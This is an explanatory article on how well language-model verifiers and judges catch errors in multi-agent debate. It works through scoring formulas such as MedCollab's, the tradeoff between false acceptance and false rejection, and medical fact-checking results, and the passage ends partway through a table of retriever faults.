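# How reliably language models check one another's reasoning in multi-agent deliberation

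## What a verifier does when language models deliberate

A large language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. One remedy is to put the same question to several models, or several copies of one model, let each read what the others wrote, and accept an answer only after some checking. Researchers call this procedure multi-agent debate, or more loosely deliberation. An agent is one of the participating models or copies, with its own instructions and sometimes its own sources. A round is one cycle in which every active agent speaks or revises once. A verifier is a model or module that decides whether to accept another agent's claim or reasoning step. Finally, an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or a weighted sum, turns the remaining answers into one.

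Many systems lack some of these parts. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. Of these designs, 38.4% had a judge, a single agent that produces the final decision, and only 6.0% had an agent assigned to check whether statements were correct. In designs with neither, the debaters do any checking themselves. The search ended in July 2025, so the review misses the most recent designs, which rely more on verifiers.

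### One question through the loop

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave their agents an exam question about a salivary gland in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The question is whether a clinician can feel an enlarged submandibular gland, which sits under the jaw, from inside the mouth, from outside, or from both, or can only find the enlargement on a radiograph. The answer is both, because the gland wraps around the back edge of the muscle that forms the floor of the mouth, so part of it lies above that muscle and part below.

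Suppose three agents answer the question independently in the first round. Agent A answers "outside only", because the gland lies below the jawbone. Agent B answers "both" and mentions the muscle. Agent C answers "outside only" and gives A's reason in different words. A majority vote at this point returns the wrong answer, two to one.

A verifier now reads the three arguments. A's premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, since a gland can lie mostly below the jaw and still have a part that a finger in the mouth can reach. A good verifier rejects that step, or gives it a low score, and passes B's argument. In the second round, each agent sees the others' arguments and the verdicts. A switches to "both" and C does not, so the same majority vote returns the right answer.

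The same loop can lead the agents to a wrong answer just as easily. "Submandibular" does mean "below the mandible", so a verifier may well find A's argument convincing. If it also marks B's remark about the muscle as unsupported, the second round starts with the only correct answer discredited. Both runs look like successful deliberation from the outside, because in each the agents disagreed, a verifier ruled, and a majority formed.

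A verifier can also judge only what the agents propose. If all three had said "outside only", even a perfect verifier could only have rejected everything. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a completeness blind spot, because a check can confirm that a proposed candidate holds without showing that nobody missed another one. This is a bigger problem for a real diagnosis, which doesn't come with a list of possible answers, than for an exam question with four options.

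### Who checks, and what they can block

In Du and colleagues' procedure, the agents review one another. Each agent's prompt contains the other agents' latest answers and reasoning, followed by a request for an updated answer. An agent can do little to block an answer it disagrees with, beyond keeping its own answer and its one vote. No agent issues a verdict, so an outsider has to infer how good the checking was from which agents changed their answers. How strictly the agents review one another also depends on the wording of the prompts. Du and colleagues found their agents rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn produced longer debates and better final answers.

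In a second arrangement, the agent that checks answers does not argue for one of its own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes the prompts for one such team, which has an evidence reader, a skeptic, a verifier and a synthesizer. The verifier is supposed to check whether the proposed answers fit the question and the debate so far. Agents without access to the supporting text are instructed to rely on their role and the debate history. A verifier without that text can catch an answer that contradicts the discussion, but not one that contradicts the text.

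*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives more power to a separate verifier, which rules on every pair of challenge and rebuttal during the debate, so its verdicts shape what the agents argue about next. The design separates judging from arguing because debaters left to themselves tend to agree early.

Other systems give the transcript to a judge after the debate ends. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), the judge reads an exchange between two agents and must return a single answer without adding arguments or evidence, so it may not supply a fact that both debaters overlooked. It can overrule either side, but it acts too late to stop an error from spreading between rounds.

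Some debate systems skip the judge when the agents agree. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, the judge decides only if the agents still disagree in the last round. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, end the debate without consulting their judge if all agents agree after round one. This saves computation, but the judge never checks a unanimous mistake. When the judge does decide, the outcome depends on a single model. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) warns that a flawed judge, such as one swayed by the order in which it reads the answers, then biases the whole system.

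A panel spreads that risk over several judges. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, built one from three copies of GPT-5.5 that decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A skeptic looks for contradictions and unsupported parts, an advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checks that the evidence covers every entity and quantity. All three read the same claim and evidence, first alone and then with one another's arguments. Two matching votes decide the verdict. The skeptic has a veto, but it applies only when neither verdict has two votes, so the skeptic cannot block a claim that the other two accept. Such a panel can draw attention to a detail that one member missed, but its members still have only the sources they were given.

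### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right claims that it blocks. Statisticians more often report the complements, which are specificity for wrong claims and sensitivity for right ones. In a deliberation, a false acceptance passes an error into the next round with the verifier's endorsement, while a false rejection may remove the right answer from the discussion when only one agent had it.

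A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a verifier's errors come from rejecting right claims or accepting wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and nearly all the disagreement came from the judge being too strict, often with answers that were correct but underspecified. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the opposite problem in models that checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. The table compares the legal judge, scaled to 1,000 answers, with a hypothetical lenient verifier that accepts exactly 96% of right claims and rejects exactly 25% of wrong ones.

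| Per 1,000 claims | Legal judge, 280 wrong | Lenient verifier, 100 wrong | Lenient verifier, 500 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 612 | 864 | 480 |
| Right but rejected (false rejection) | 108 | 36 | 20 |
| Wrong but accepted (false acceptance) | 9 | 75 | 375 |
| Wrong and rejected | 271 | 25 | 125 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 88.3% | 88.9% | 60.5% |
| Wrong claims among those accepted | 1.4% | 8.0% | 43.9% |

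The legal judge and the lenient verifier have nearly the same accuracy when the lenient verifier sees 100 wrong claims in 1,000. But the legal judge passes about 3% of the wrong claims that reach it, while the lenient verifier passes 75%. With so few wrong claims, a verifier that accepted everything would be 90% accurate, which is better than the lenient one.

The last column shows the same lenient verifier, with the same two error rates, facing a harder set of claims. If r is the share of claims that are right, then

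accuracy of the verdicts = r × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − r) × (1 − false acceptance rate).

When r is close to one, the false acceptance rate contributes little to the sum. A verifier tested on easy questions can therefore score well and still fail on hard ones, where the agents are often wrong and the verifier is needed.

This happens with current models too. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so approving every answer would have been nearly as accurate. On questions with images, GPT-5.5 as verifier accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. Its overall accuracy there was 70.0%, which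 doesn't show how often it accepted wrong answers. These verifiers judged a chosen option rather than a clinical argument, so the exact rates may not carry over to medicine, but overall accuracy can hide accepted errors there too.

The mix of claims matters again when researchers measure a system's accuracy by the share of its answers a verifier accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a judge with a 30% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate. This judge overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for systems above that. A system that is right 50% of the time would appear to score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear to score 84%. Correcting the distortion requires both error rates. Researchers can subtract the false acceptance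 rate from the accepted share, then divide the result by one minus the sum of the two rates.

### From the debates of 2023 to dedicated verifiers

Much later work followed the pattern set by Du and colleagues, who mostly ran three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT for two rounds of debate. On arithmetic, accuracy was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote and 81.8% with debate. On grade-school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. They tested about a hundred questions per task, so the margins of error are wide. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one.

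They also reported that debates usually ended in agreement, but the agreed answer was sometimes wrong and the agents still affirmed it confidently. To score generated biographies of computer scientists, they used a language model as the verifier, asking ChatGPT whether each text was consistent with a list of reference facts.

In the same year, Smit, Duckworth and colleagues compared debate strategies on three sets of medical questions in *Are we going MAD?* and reported that their own new strategy, based on how far agents agree, beat the published ones. The enlarged study, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024), covers seven datasets and is much less favorable to debate. Debate did not reliably beat self-consistency (sampling one model several times and keeping the most frequent answer). On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from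 the US medical licensing exam, the best configuration of a single GPT-3.5 agent scored 60%, the best debate scored 64%, and a prompting method without debate scored 65%.

That study also tested Multi-Persona, a system in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disagrees by design, and a judge decides. Its final answers were worse on average than the first agent's opening answers. Smit and colleagues then told the devil in its prompt what percentage of the time to agree. A high percentage improved accuracy by about 15% on a subset of the licensing questions, and Multi-Persona went from the worst method on MedQA to the best. On arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead, however, agreement reduced accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the effect of agreement depends on how often the opening answers are right. When most are right, a devil that usually objects produces mostly false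 rejections, and when a puzzle misleads the first agent, a devil that usually agrees produces false acceptances. In both cases, the change in accuracy came from an agreement rate set before the devil read the argument.

Later designers added separate components or scoring methods to check reasoning. In a 2024 system described in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, one agent generates arguments, a verifier tests them over several iterations, and a third component with a symbolic solver makes the decision. *Tool-MAD* scores each agent's answers for faithfulness and relevance and uses the scores in the next round, and the diagnostic system MedCollab has an explicit scoring formula. As Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Debate Helps*, debate often fails to beat simple majority voting, so designers had reason to look for something stronger than conversation.

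### A better answer does not vouch for the verifier

Researchers usually test a verifier by adding it to a system and seeing whether the final answers improve. This tests the whole system, which can improve for reasons that have little to do with sound checking. Bilgin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the arguments of much smaller models by scoring them. With three agents running on Phi-4-mini, the judge raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test to 67.2%, the best result for that model, and the researchers attribute the gain to the judge's strength. But a strong model may already know the answer, and the final score does not show whether the judge weighed the arguments well or favoured whichever one reached the answer it would have given on its own.

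A verifier can judge every claim correctly and still leave the result unchanged, because no agent proposed the right answer or because the aggregation rule let other votes outweigh the verifier's verdict.

An answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is false. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that picked the correct option for a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and the picture for a scene from an operation. The other agents did not correct the misreading, and the discussion amplified it. The agent's initial choice was correct by the answer key, but a verifier that passed its account of the image would have made a false acceptance. Only someone who compared that account with the image could have counted that error.

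## How a verifier turns an argument into a score

A verifier that outputs only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show whether a rejected argument failed on its evidence, its reasoning or its conclusion. Some newer designs therefore have the verifier rate an argument on several criteria and combine the ratings with a formula. *MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives such a formula for a system that reads a patient's record and writes a diagnostic report, so readers can calculate what kinds of argument would pass.

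### The argument a specialist has to submit

MedCollab imitates a hospital consultation. A general practitioner agent reads the case and picks the five most relevant of 23 specialist agents. Other agents turn raw laboratory, imaging and pathology findings into structured reports, which are combined with the original record to form the evidence base. A specialist drops out if it finds no condition in its field that the evidence base supports.

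The remaining specialists can't simply name a disease. They fill in a five-part form based on the Issue-Based Information System, a scheme from 1970 for laying out discussions. Take an invented patient, a man of 61 who fell from a ladder four days ago and has mostly stayed in bed since. His left side hurts when he breathes in, and this morning he became short of breath. An X-ray shows a broken rib. The examining doctor also noted a soft swelling between two ribs that grows when he coughs. Nobody has ordered a CT scan. A specialist proposing a rib fracture would submit the following:

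- The issue is the clinical question, here what explains the pain in the man's side.
- The position is the proposed diagnosis, a rib fracture.
- The argument connects the two: a broken rib moves with each breath, so breathing in hurts.
- The evidence consists of passages from the record, such as the note about the fall and the X-ray report.
- The reference knowledge is general medicine, such as a statement that blows to the chest often break ribs. It can come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, or from what the underlying language model remembers.

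The verifier treats a position as valid only when the key claims in its argument link to at least one passage of patient evidence and one passage of medical knowledge.

### The formula and three diagnoses

The verifier then rates the submission from 0 to 1 on four criteria. Evidence support (ES) is how well the patient's own record supports the diagnosis, and knowledge support (KS) is how well medical knowledge does. Plausibility (PS) is how believable the diagnosis is. Contradiction (CS) is how far the diagnosis conflicts with the record or with medical knowledge. A high contradiction rating is bad, so the formula uses one minus that rating:

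V = (a × ES + b × KS + c × PS + d × (1 − CS)) / (a + b + c + d)

Zhan and colleagues start all four weights at 1, which makes V a plain average. The system accepts a diagnosis if V is at least 0.7. They don't explain why they chose 0.7.

The table applies the formula to three diagnoses for the man who fell, with invented ratings.

| Diagnosis | Evidence support | Knowledge support | Plausibility | Contradiction | V | Verdict |
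|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.950 | Accepted |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.725 | Accepted |
| Lung hernia | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.650 | Rejected |

The fracture passes easily, as it should. Almost nothing in the record points specifically to a clot, so the verifier gives it 0.1 for support from the record. It rates knowledge and plausibility at 0.9 because clots in the lung cause sudden breathlessness and pain on breathing in, and days in bed after an injury make them more likely. Nothing in the record rules a clot out, so the last score is 1. The average is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1) / 4 = 0.725, and the clot passes too.

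A doctor would be right to worry about a clot here and order a scan. A clot would belong in the final report's section for alternative diagnoses. But the system also builds its final diagnosis from the accepted diagnoses, and the need to rule out a clot doesn't establish that the patient has one.

In this case the evidence rating could not have changed the verdict. The four terms must add up to 2.8 for a score of 0.7, and the clot's other three terms already do. Even with an evidence rating of zero, the clot would score exactly 0.7 and pass.

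This happens because a diagnosis can do well on three of the four terms by sounding medically reasonable. Knowledge support and plausibility both depend largely on whether the diagnosis makes sense for patients of this kind. A diagnosis that does rarely conflicts with medical knowledge, so it tends to do well on the contradiction term too. That term also covers conflicts with the record, but a record can contradict a diagnosis only if somebody looked for the relevant sign. The clot gets full marks because nobody did the scan. Zhan and colleagues designed MedCollab partly for online consultations, where records are fragmentary and so least likely to contain a finding that contradicts a wrong diagnosis.

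The formula can also produce false rejections. In a lung hernia, a piece of lung pushes out between the ribs, and a swelling that grows with coughing is a typical sign. The condition is rare, so a verifier may find little literature on it and rate it implausible. The hernia then fails at 0.65, even though its evidence rating is eight times the clot's.

Different weights would change these verdicts. The clot would fail if the weight on patient evidence rose from 1 to above about 1.17, and the hernia would pass only once that weight reached 3. Equal weights are not a neutral choice in this example, because they determine whether a diagnosis with almost no support from the record passes.

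MedCollab also uses this formula to rate proposed relations between accepted diagnoses. It links the diagnoses into chains, such as trauma leading to a rib fracture, then to blood around the lung, then to anemia. A chain's total is the sum of its relations' ratings, each multiplied by the weight of the agent that supports the relation. No term in the sum can be negative, so adding a relation never lowers the total. Zhan and colleagues restrict the choice of chain by how much evidence it covers and whether it contains contradictions. But the wrongly accepted diagnosis of a clot creates no contradiction, and it is plausible that a fracture led to bed rest and then to a clot.

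### What a link to the record proves

The linking rule partly closes this gap. If a specialist claimed that a scan had shown a clot when there was no scan report to cite, the verifier should declare the position invalid whatever its score. The rule also rules out diagnoses with no patient evidence, which the formula alone can accept.

Linking each claim to a source doesn't prevent the clot diagnosis in the example. The specialist can cite the notes about breathlessness and four days in bed, and add a statement that immobility raises the risk of clots. These links are all genuine, but a man with a broken rib may also be short of breath because deep breaths hurt. A passage supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it would be less likely to appear if the diagnosis were wrong, and a link doesn't establish that.

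The rule is weaker for medical knowledge, because the required passage may come from the language model's own memory. A model can therefore propose a diagnosis and then supply the medical statement that supports it. A statement from PubMed at least exists independently of the argument, although it describes patients in general rather than this one. The specialist also chooses which passages to cite and has no obvious reason to include those that count against its argument. The contradiction rating has to account for what the specialist left out, which is possible only if the verifier reads the rest of the record as well as the cited passages.

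Zhan and colleagues do not specify which claims count as key, or whether each key claim needs its own pair of passages. Their formal definition of an accepted diagnosis includes only the score of 0.7. Presumably the linking rule comes before the score, but someone who implemented only the equation would leave the rule out.

### A minimum for each component

When ratings are averaged, a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low rating on another, unless the verifier also sets a minimum. If it required an evidence rating of at least 0.5, the clot would fail with its rating of 0.1, however plausible it sounded, and the fracture would still pass.

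The hernia diagnosis meets the evidence minimum, but its average is still too low. Lowering the acceptance score to 0.6 would accept the hernia, while the evidence minimum would still reject the clot. But a minimum of 0.5 on every component would reject the hernia again, because its plausibility is only 0.3. A minimum on plausibility in effect excludes rare diseases, so it makes more sense to set minimums only for the ratings that depend on the individual patient.

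Minimums also make the system more sensitive to mistakes in a single rating. Suppose the verifier overlooks the note about the swelling and rates the evidence for the hernia at 0.4 instead of 0.8. Under equal weights, this mistake lowers the average by 0.1, but with a minimum of 0.5, it causes a rejection whatever the other ratings are. A designer who adds a minimum therefore needs to know how accurate the rating it applies to is.

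CHAL, the debate system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, applies a strict version of this idea. Its agents write their beliefs as networks of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, each with a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If a claim about a clot depended on an item of strength 0.1, the claim's strength could not exceed 0.1.

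Even CHAL returns to averaging at the top of the network. It calculates the strength of an agent's overall position by multiplying the average strength of the agent's n active claims by n / (n + 1), which favours positions with more claims. One claim of strength 0.7 therefore gives a position of strength 0.35, while four claims of strength 0.5 give 0.40. As in MedCollab, adding material of middling quality can raise the score.

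### Scoring two sides against each other

Unlike MedCollab's verifier, CHAL's adjudicator, the separate verifier that rules on each challenge and rebuttal, compares the two sides' scores rather than holding an argument to a fixed pass mark. It rates both the challenger and the defender on logic and ethics, then combines each side's two ratings using user-chosen weights that add up to one. If the challenger's total exceeds the defender's by a set margin, the critique stands. If the defender leads by that margin, the rebuttal stands. Otherwise the dispute remains unresolved.

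Changing the weights can change the winner even when the arguments and their ratings stay the same. Suppose the challenger gets 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender gets 0.5 and 0.9, and a side needs a lead of 0.2 to win. The challenger wins by 0.3 if all the weight is on logic, and the defender wins by 0.5 if it is all on ethics. With equal weights, the totals are 0.6 and 0.7, so the defender's lead is too small and neither side wins.

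The designers saw such a reversal when they had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debate whether free will exists, ten times under each set of weights, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The Empiricist came out ahead in eight of the ten debates when only logic counted, but the Supernaturalist came out ahead in nine when only ethics counted, though the arguments were much the same. The share of unresolved disputes rose from 7.8% under the logic weights to 73.2% under the ethics weights, because the agents mostly argued about logical points and so gave the adjudicator little to rate on ethics. Since the question has no agreed answer, the experiment shows that the weights could decide the outcome but not which weights produced better verdicts.

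A criterion can still influence the score when its weight is zero. The designers note that a language model has values from its training that a setting in the formula can't remove. An adjudicator told to rate only logic may still rate an argument higher because its conclusion fits those values.

A verdict based on a margin also depends only on the difference between the two scores. A challenge rated 0.4 beats a rebuttal rated 0.2 by as much as 0.9 beats 0.7, even though 0.4 on CHAL's published scale for logic describes an argument with significant gaps or fallacies. This may be acceptable in a debate without a right answer. An absolute threshold like MedCollab's has an advantage in diagnosis, where the better of two bad arguments can still point to the wrong disease.

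### Three judges and a limit on disagreement

In MedCollab and CHAL, one agent supplies all the ratings. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) divides the rating among three verifiers that check reasoning about images one step at a time. A visual verifier checks whether the image shows what the step describes, a logical verifier checks whether the step follows from the previous ones, and a contextual verifier checks whether the step stays on the question. Each gives a score between 0 and 1 without seeing the others' scores.

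Their formula then pulls the three scores toward one another. Verifier i's adjusted score is

adjusted score = (average of the others' adjusted scores + λ × own original score) / (1 + λ)

where λ is that verifier's "stubbornness". The visual verifier has the highest value, 1.5, followed by the logical verifier at 1.0 and the contextual one at 0.8. The three equations depend on one another, but they always have exactly one joint solution, which a computer finds directly. The verifiers themselves never discuss anything or change their minds.

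A step passes only if the mean of its adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is below 0.1. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, the original scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, with the 0.3 coming from the logical verifier. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean of 0.71 is high enough, but the step fails because their average distance from it is 0.11. Three original scores of 0.7 have the same starting mean and pass both tests.

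According to the supplement to *VERDICT*, the adjustment leaves the average exactly unchanged only when all three verifiers are equally stubborn, a condition the main text omits. Here the average rises from 0.700 to 0.708, which matters only for steps very close to the threshold.

The limit on disagreement in *VERDICT* can be applied to the three diagnoses by treating the four MedCollab terms as scores from four verifiers, each with a stubbornness of 1. The clot keeps its average of 0.725 but fails because its average distance is 0.134. The fracture passes with a distance of 0.011. The hernia's average is now high enough, since *VERDICT* requires only more than 0.6, but it fails with a distance of 0.107. The limit therefore rejects the clot, but it treats a familiar disease without patient evidence much like an unfamiliar disease with plenty of it.

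Sinha and colleagues tested their method on six sets of image questions, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as the reasoner and all three verifiers. At each step, the reasoner wrote three candidate continuations, and the system used the verifiers' scores to choose which one to keep. Average accuracy was 66.31% without a verifier, 68.70% when the system kept the candidate with the highest average score, and 70.15% with the full method. Keeping the candidate whose lowest score was highest gave 66.90%, hardly better than the 66.87% from choosing at random. Relying on the lowest score is risky because one verifier's mistaken low score can rule out a good candidate. However, the experiment used the lowest score to rank candidates rather than as a fixed cutoff, and none of the questions came from clinical practice.

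The scores were less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular step. On a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning, 62% of accepted steps belonged to chains that ended in the right answer, compared with 59% of all steps. Among steps that had a high average score but too much disagreement between verifiers, the figure was 54%. Disagreement is therefore a weak sign that a chain will end in a wrong answer. These percentages don't measure whether the steps themselves were sound, since a sound step can belong to a chain that goes wrong later.

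The formula cannot make up for poor scores. When the researchers replaced the verifiers with 2-billion-parameter models on the same spatial test, the full method scored 0.44 points below the reasoner alone. The loss was 1.65 points with simple averaging. If all three verifiers confidently make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the step passes.

### Where the ratings come from

In MedCollab, the verifier agent assigns all four ratings using what Zhan and colleagues describe only as a fixed scoring rubric. A rating of 0.9 for evidence support is therefore a language model's opinion, not a measured probability that the evidence supports the diagnosis. Calculating an exact average of the ratings doesn't make them more accurate.

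The four ratings may not be independent either. Human raters who like one aspect of a piece of work tend to rate its other aspects more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that a model's separate ratings were still correlated after allowing for the essay's overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 across the models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The researchers caution that these values depend heavily on how the scores are calibrated, and results for essays may not apply to diagnoses. But if a persuasive account of a blood clot raises the evidence rating from 0.1 to 0.5, the argument will pass even if the verifier requires a minimum evidence rating of 0.5.

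One precaution is to have the model judge each criterion in a separate request, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs. Zhan and colleagues don't say whether their verifier does this.

Zhan and colleagues report no comparison between the MedCollab verifier's four component ratings and clinicians' judgements of the same arguments, so their results don't show how often the verifier gives 0.9 where a physician would give 0.1. In the study, two physicians reviewed a tenth of the cases to make sure that converting the records to a common format had not added any information. Clinicians also rated two sample reports per hospital department, which another model then used as a guide for rating the rest, and they commented on a case study.

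*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering questions about a judge itself requires either trusted reference labels or tests with differently worded instructions. Reference labels give the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each criterion. Differently worded instructions show whether the ratings depend on the rubric's phrasing. Repeating the same prompt provides neither kind of evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

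To test MedCollab's verifier, physicians would need to see the full record and each submitted argument, and rate the four criteria without knowing the verifier's ratings. The sample would have to include arguments the verifier rejected, or nobody could count its false rejections. It should also include many believable diagnoses with little support in the record, because the formula protects least against those. The five-part form would make the physicians' task easier than usual, since each argument comes with the passages that are supposed to support it.

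## Checking claims against patient records and medical literature

MedCollab's formula works only if the verifier can tell whether a passage supports a diagnosis. Researchers have tested this skill on its own with a procedure called retrieve-then-verify, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages about a claim and a language model uses them to decide whether the claim holds. The documents have to suit the claim. A model can use medical literature to check whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, but it needs the patient's record to check whether she took the drug.

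### From a long answer to a verdict

The procedure starts by splitting an answer into claims short enough to check one at a time. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows that medical advice is hard to split because so much of it is conditional. One answer in the paper's dataset advised seeing a specialist if certain tests were rare. FActScore, a method developed on biographies, turned this into the claim "The tests are rare", which was not in the answer. Of the 75 claims that FActScore extracted from three answers, only 14 were fit to check, compared with 28 of 39 for the paper's own method. A third method, VeriScore, produced 10 claims, 9 of them usable, but it was selective and extracted none from 14.7% of the 300 answers in the dataset, so a verifier could not have caught any errors in those answers.

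A search program, called a retriever, then uses each claim as a query and returns the closest passages. The right document may be missing from the collection or rank below less useful ones. Passages can also be on topic without settling whether the claim is true. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, quote a chatbot's claim that a scan checks for placenta accreta, which the chatbot describes as a placenta lying too low. That condition is called placenta previa. In placenta accreta, the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the uterus. The search found passages about both conditions, but the ones quoted in the paper don't state that the two differ. Medical authors rarely deny a mix-up that nobody has published, so the verifier has to infer the contradiction from separate definitions.

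The verifier next decides which passages to rely on and gives one of four verdicts. The verdict is "supported" if the relevant passages agree with the claim, "refuted" if they contradict it, and "ambiguous" if some support it while others contradict it. If the passages are irrelevant or insufficient, the verdict is "no evidence".

Even a good passage may put the facts differently from the claim. Suppose the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and the passage gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. These agree for anyone weighing 40 to 80 kg. A verifier that only looks for the number 400 may answer "no evidence". A verifier that does the arithmetic still has to assume a weight, and the dose would be too high for an adult of 35 kg. It should also check whether the passage is about adults, because doctors mostly use weight-based doses for children.

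### How many errors the procedure catches

Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested the procedure on MedExpert, a set of 540 chatbot answers that clinicians had checked for errors. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which uses the same data, practising clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five models answered each one. The models include Llama-2 7B, so some of the errors come from a much weaker generation of chatbots. Clinicians marked factual errors in 225 of roughly 10,200 sentences (about 2.2%).

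The researchers split the answers into 27,751 claims and tried four retrievers and six verifiers. Their main collection held 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. They left out Wikipedia because searches of it sometimes returned dialogue from medical dramas. They also had five clinicians recheck the 225 marked sentences, which form a double-checked subset. The clinicians confirmed errors in 86 and cleared the other 139.

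The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 with the best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The system rejects a sentence if any claim in it receives one of the listed verdicts. Recall is the share of the clinicians' errors that the system rejects, so a recall of 17.0% means a false acceptance rate of 83.0%. Precision is the share of rejected sentences that contain an error. Precision for the full set is calculated from the published recall and F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

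| Verdicts that count as a rejection | Recall, full set | Precision, full set | Recall, double-checked | Precision, double-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 17.0% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 33.9% | 3.2% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Everything except supported | 45.1% | 3.0% | 55.8% | 47.1% |

When only "refuted" verdicts counted as rejections, the system caught about 38 errors in the full set and rejected about 640 sentences that no clinician had objected to. When every verdict except "supported" counted, it caught about 101 errors but rejected about 3,300 sentences, a third of the dataset. Clinicians had marked errors in about one in 33 of those sentences.

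Precision is this low mainly because errors are rare. The system refuted only about 6.5% of the sentences that clinicians had left unmarked. *MedFact* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese medical texts, has 1,058 correct texts and 1,058 with an error. If the system refuted 17% of the errors and 6.5% of the correct texts in such an even mix, as it did here, its precision would be about 72%, although it would still miss the other 83% of the errors.

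### Why ready-made claims are easier

The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 and the same retriever on four existing collections of health and science claims. The table counts only "refuted" as a rejection. Its first column shows how many of each collection's source documents, matched by title, are also among the 30.3 million passages.

| Collection | Source documents available | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
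| SciFact | 90.1% | 81.4% | 57.3% |
| SciFact-Open | 81.5% | 78.7% | 67.3% |
| HealthVer | 41.7% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| CovidFact | 14.1% | 33.7% | 94.8% |
| MedExpert, double-checked | unknown | 25.6% | 56.4% |

Experts wrote SciFact's claims from research abstracts, so a passage that refutes a false claim nearly always exists, and the retriever can usually find it. Recall on HealthVer and CovidFact is less than half of that on SciFact because most of their documents are missing from the collection. CovidFact's precision is high partly because 68% of its claims are false. On SciFact, counting every verdict except "supported" as a judgment that the claim is false raises recall to 97.0% and lowers precision to 35.5%. Much of that drop is not the verifier's fault, since SciFact's annotators found no evidence either way for 416 of the 1,109 claims.

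A wider search did not appear to help, which suggests that missing documents were not the whole problem. When Huang and colleagues replaced their collection with Google results, recall on the double-checked subset fell from 25.6% to 17.4%, and with Google Scholar it fell to 15.1%. The subset contains only 86 errors, and neither difference is statistically significant.

One of their examples shows how a wider search can do harm. A chatbot had written that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. The clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis that requires a measured drop in blood pressure, and that dizziness is only a possible symptom. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when it read passages from the medical collection. When it read Google results, it called the claim supported and quoted a UCLA Health page that puts "orthostatic hypotension" in brackets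 after "Feeling dizzy when standing up". The Mayo Clinic and Cleveland Clinic pages in the same results correctly describe dizziness as something the condition may cause, but GPT-5.4 counted these as support too.

### Faults in the passages

To find out where the procedure fails, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 passages from each retriever. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 50. MedCPT is a retriever trained on searches of biomedical literature. RRF-2 combines it with keyword search, and RRF-4 adds two more retrievers. Qwen3 is a general-purpose retriever.

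| Share of passages | MedCPT | RRF-2 | RRF-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the claim | 35.0% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Related subject, but not the same one | 28.5% | 31.5% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
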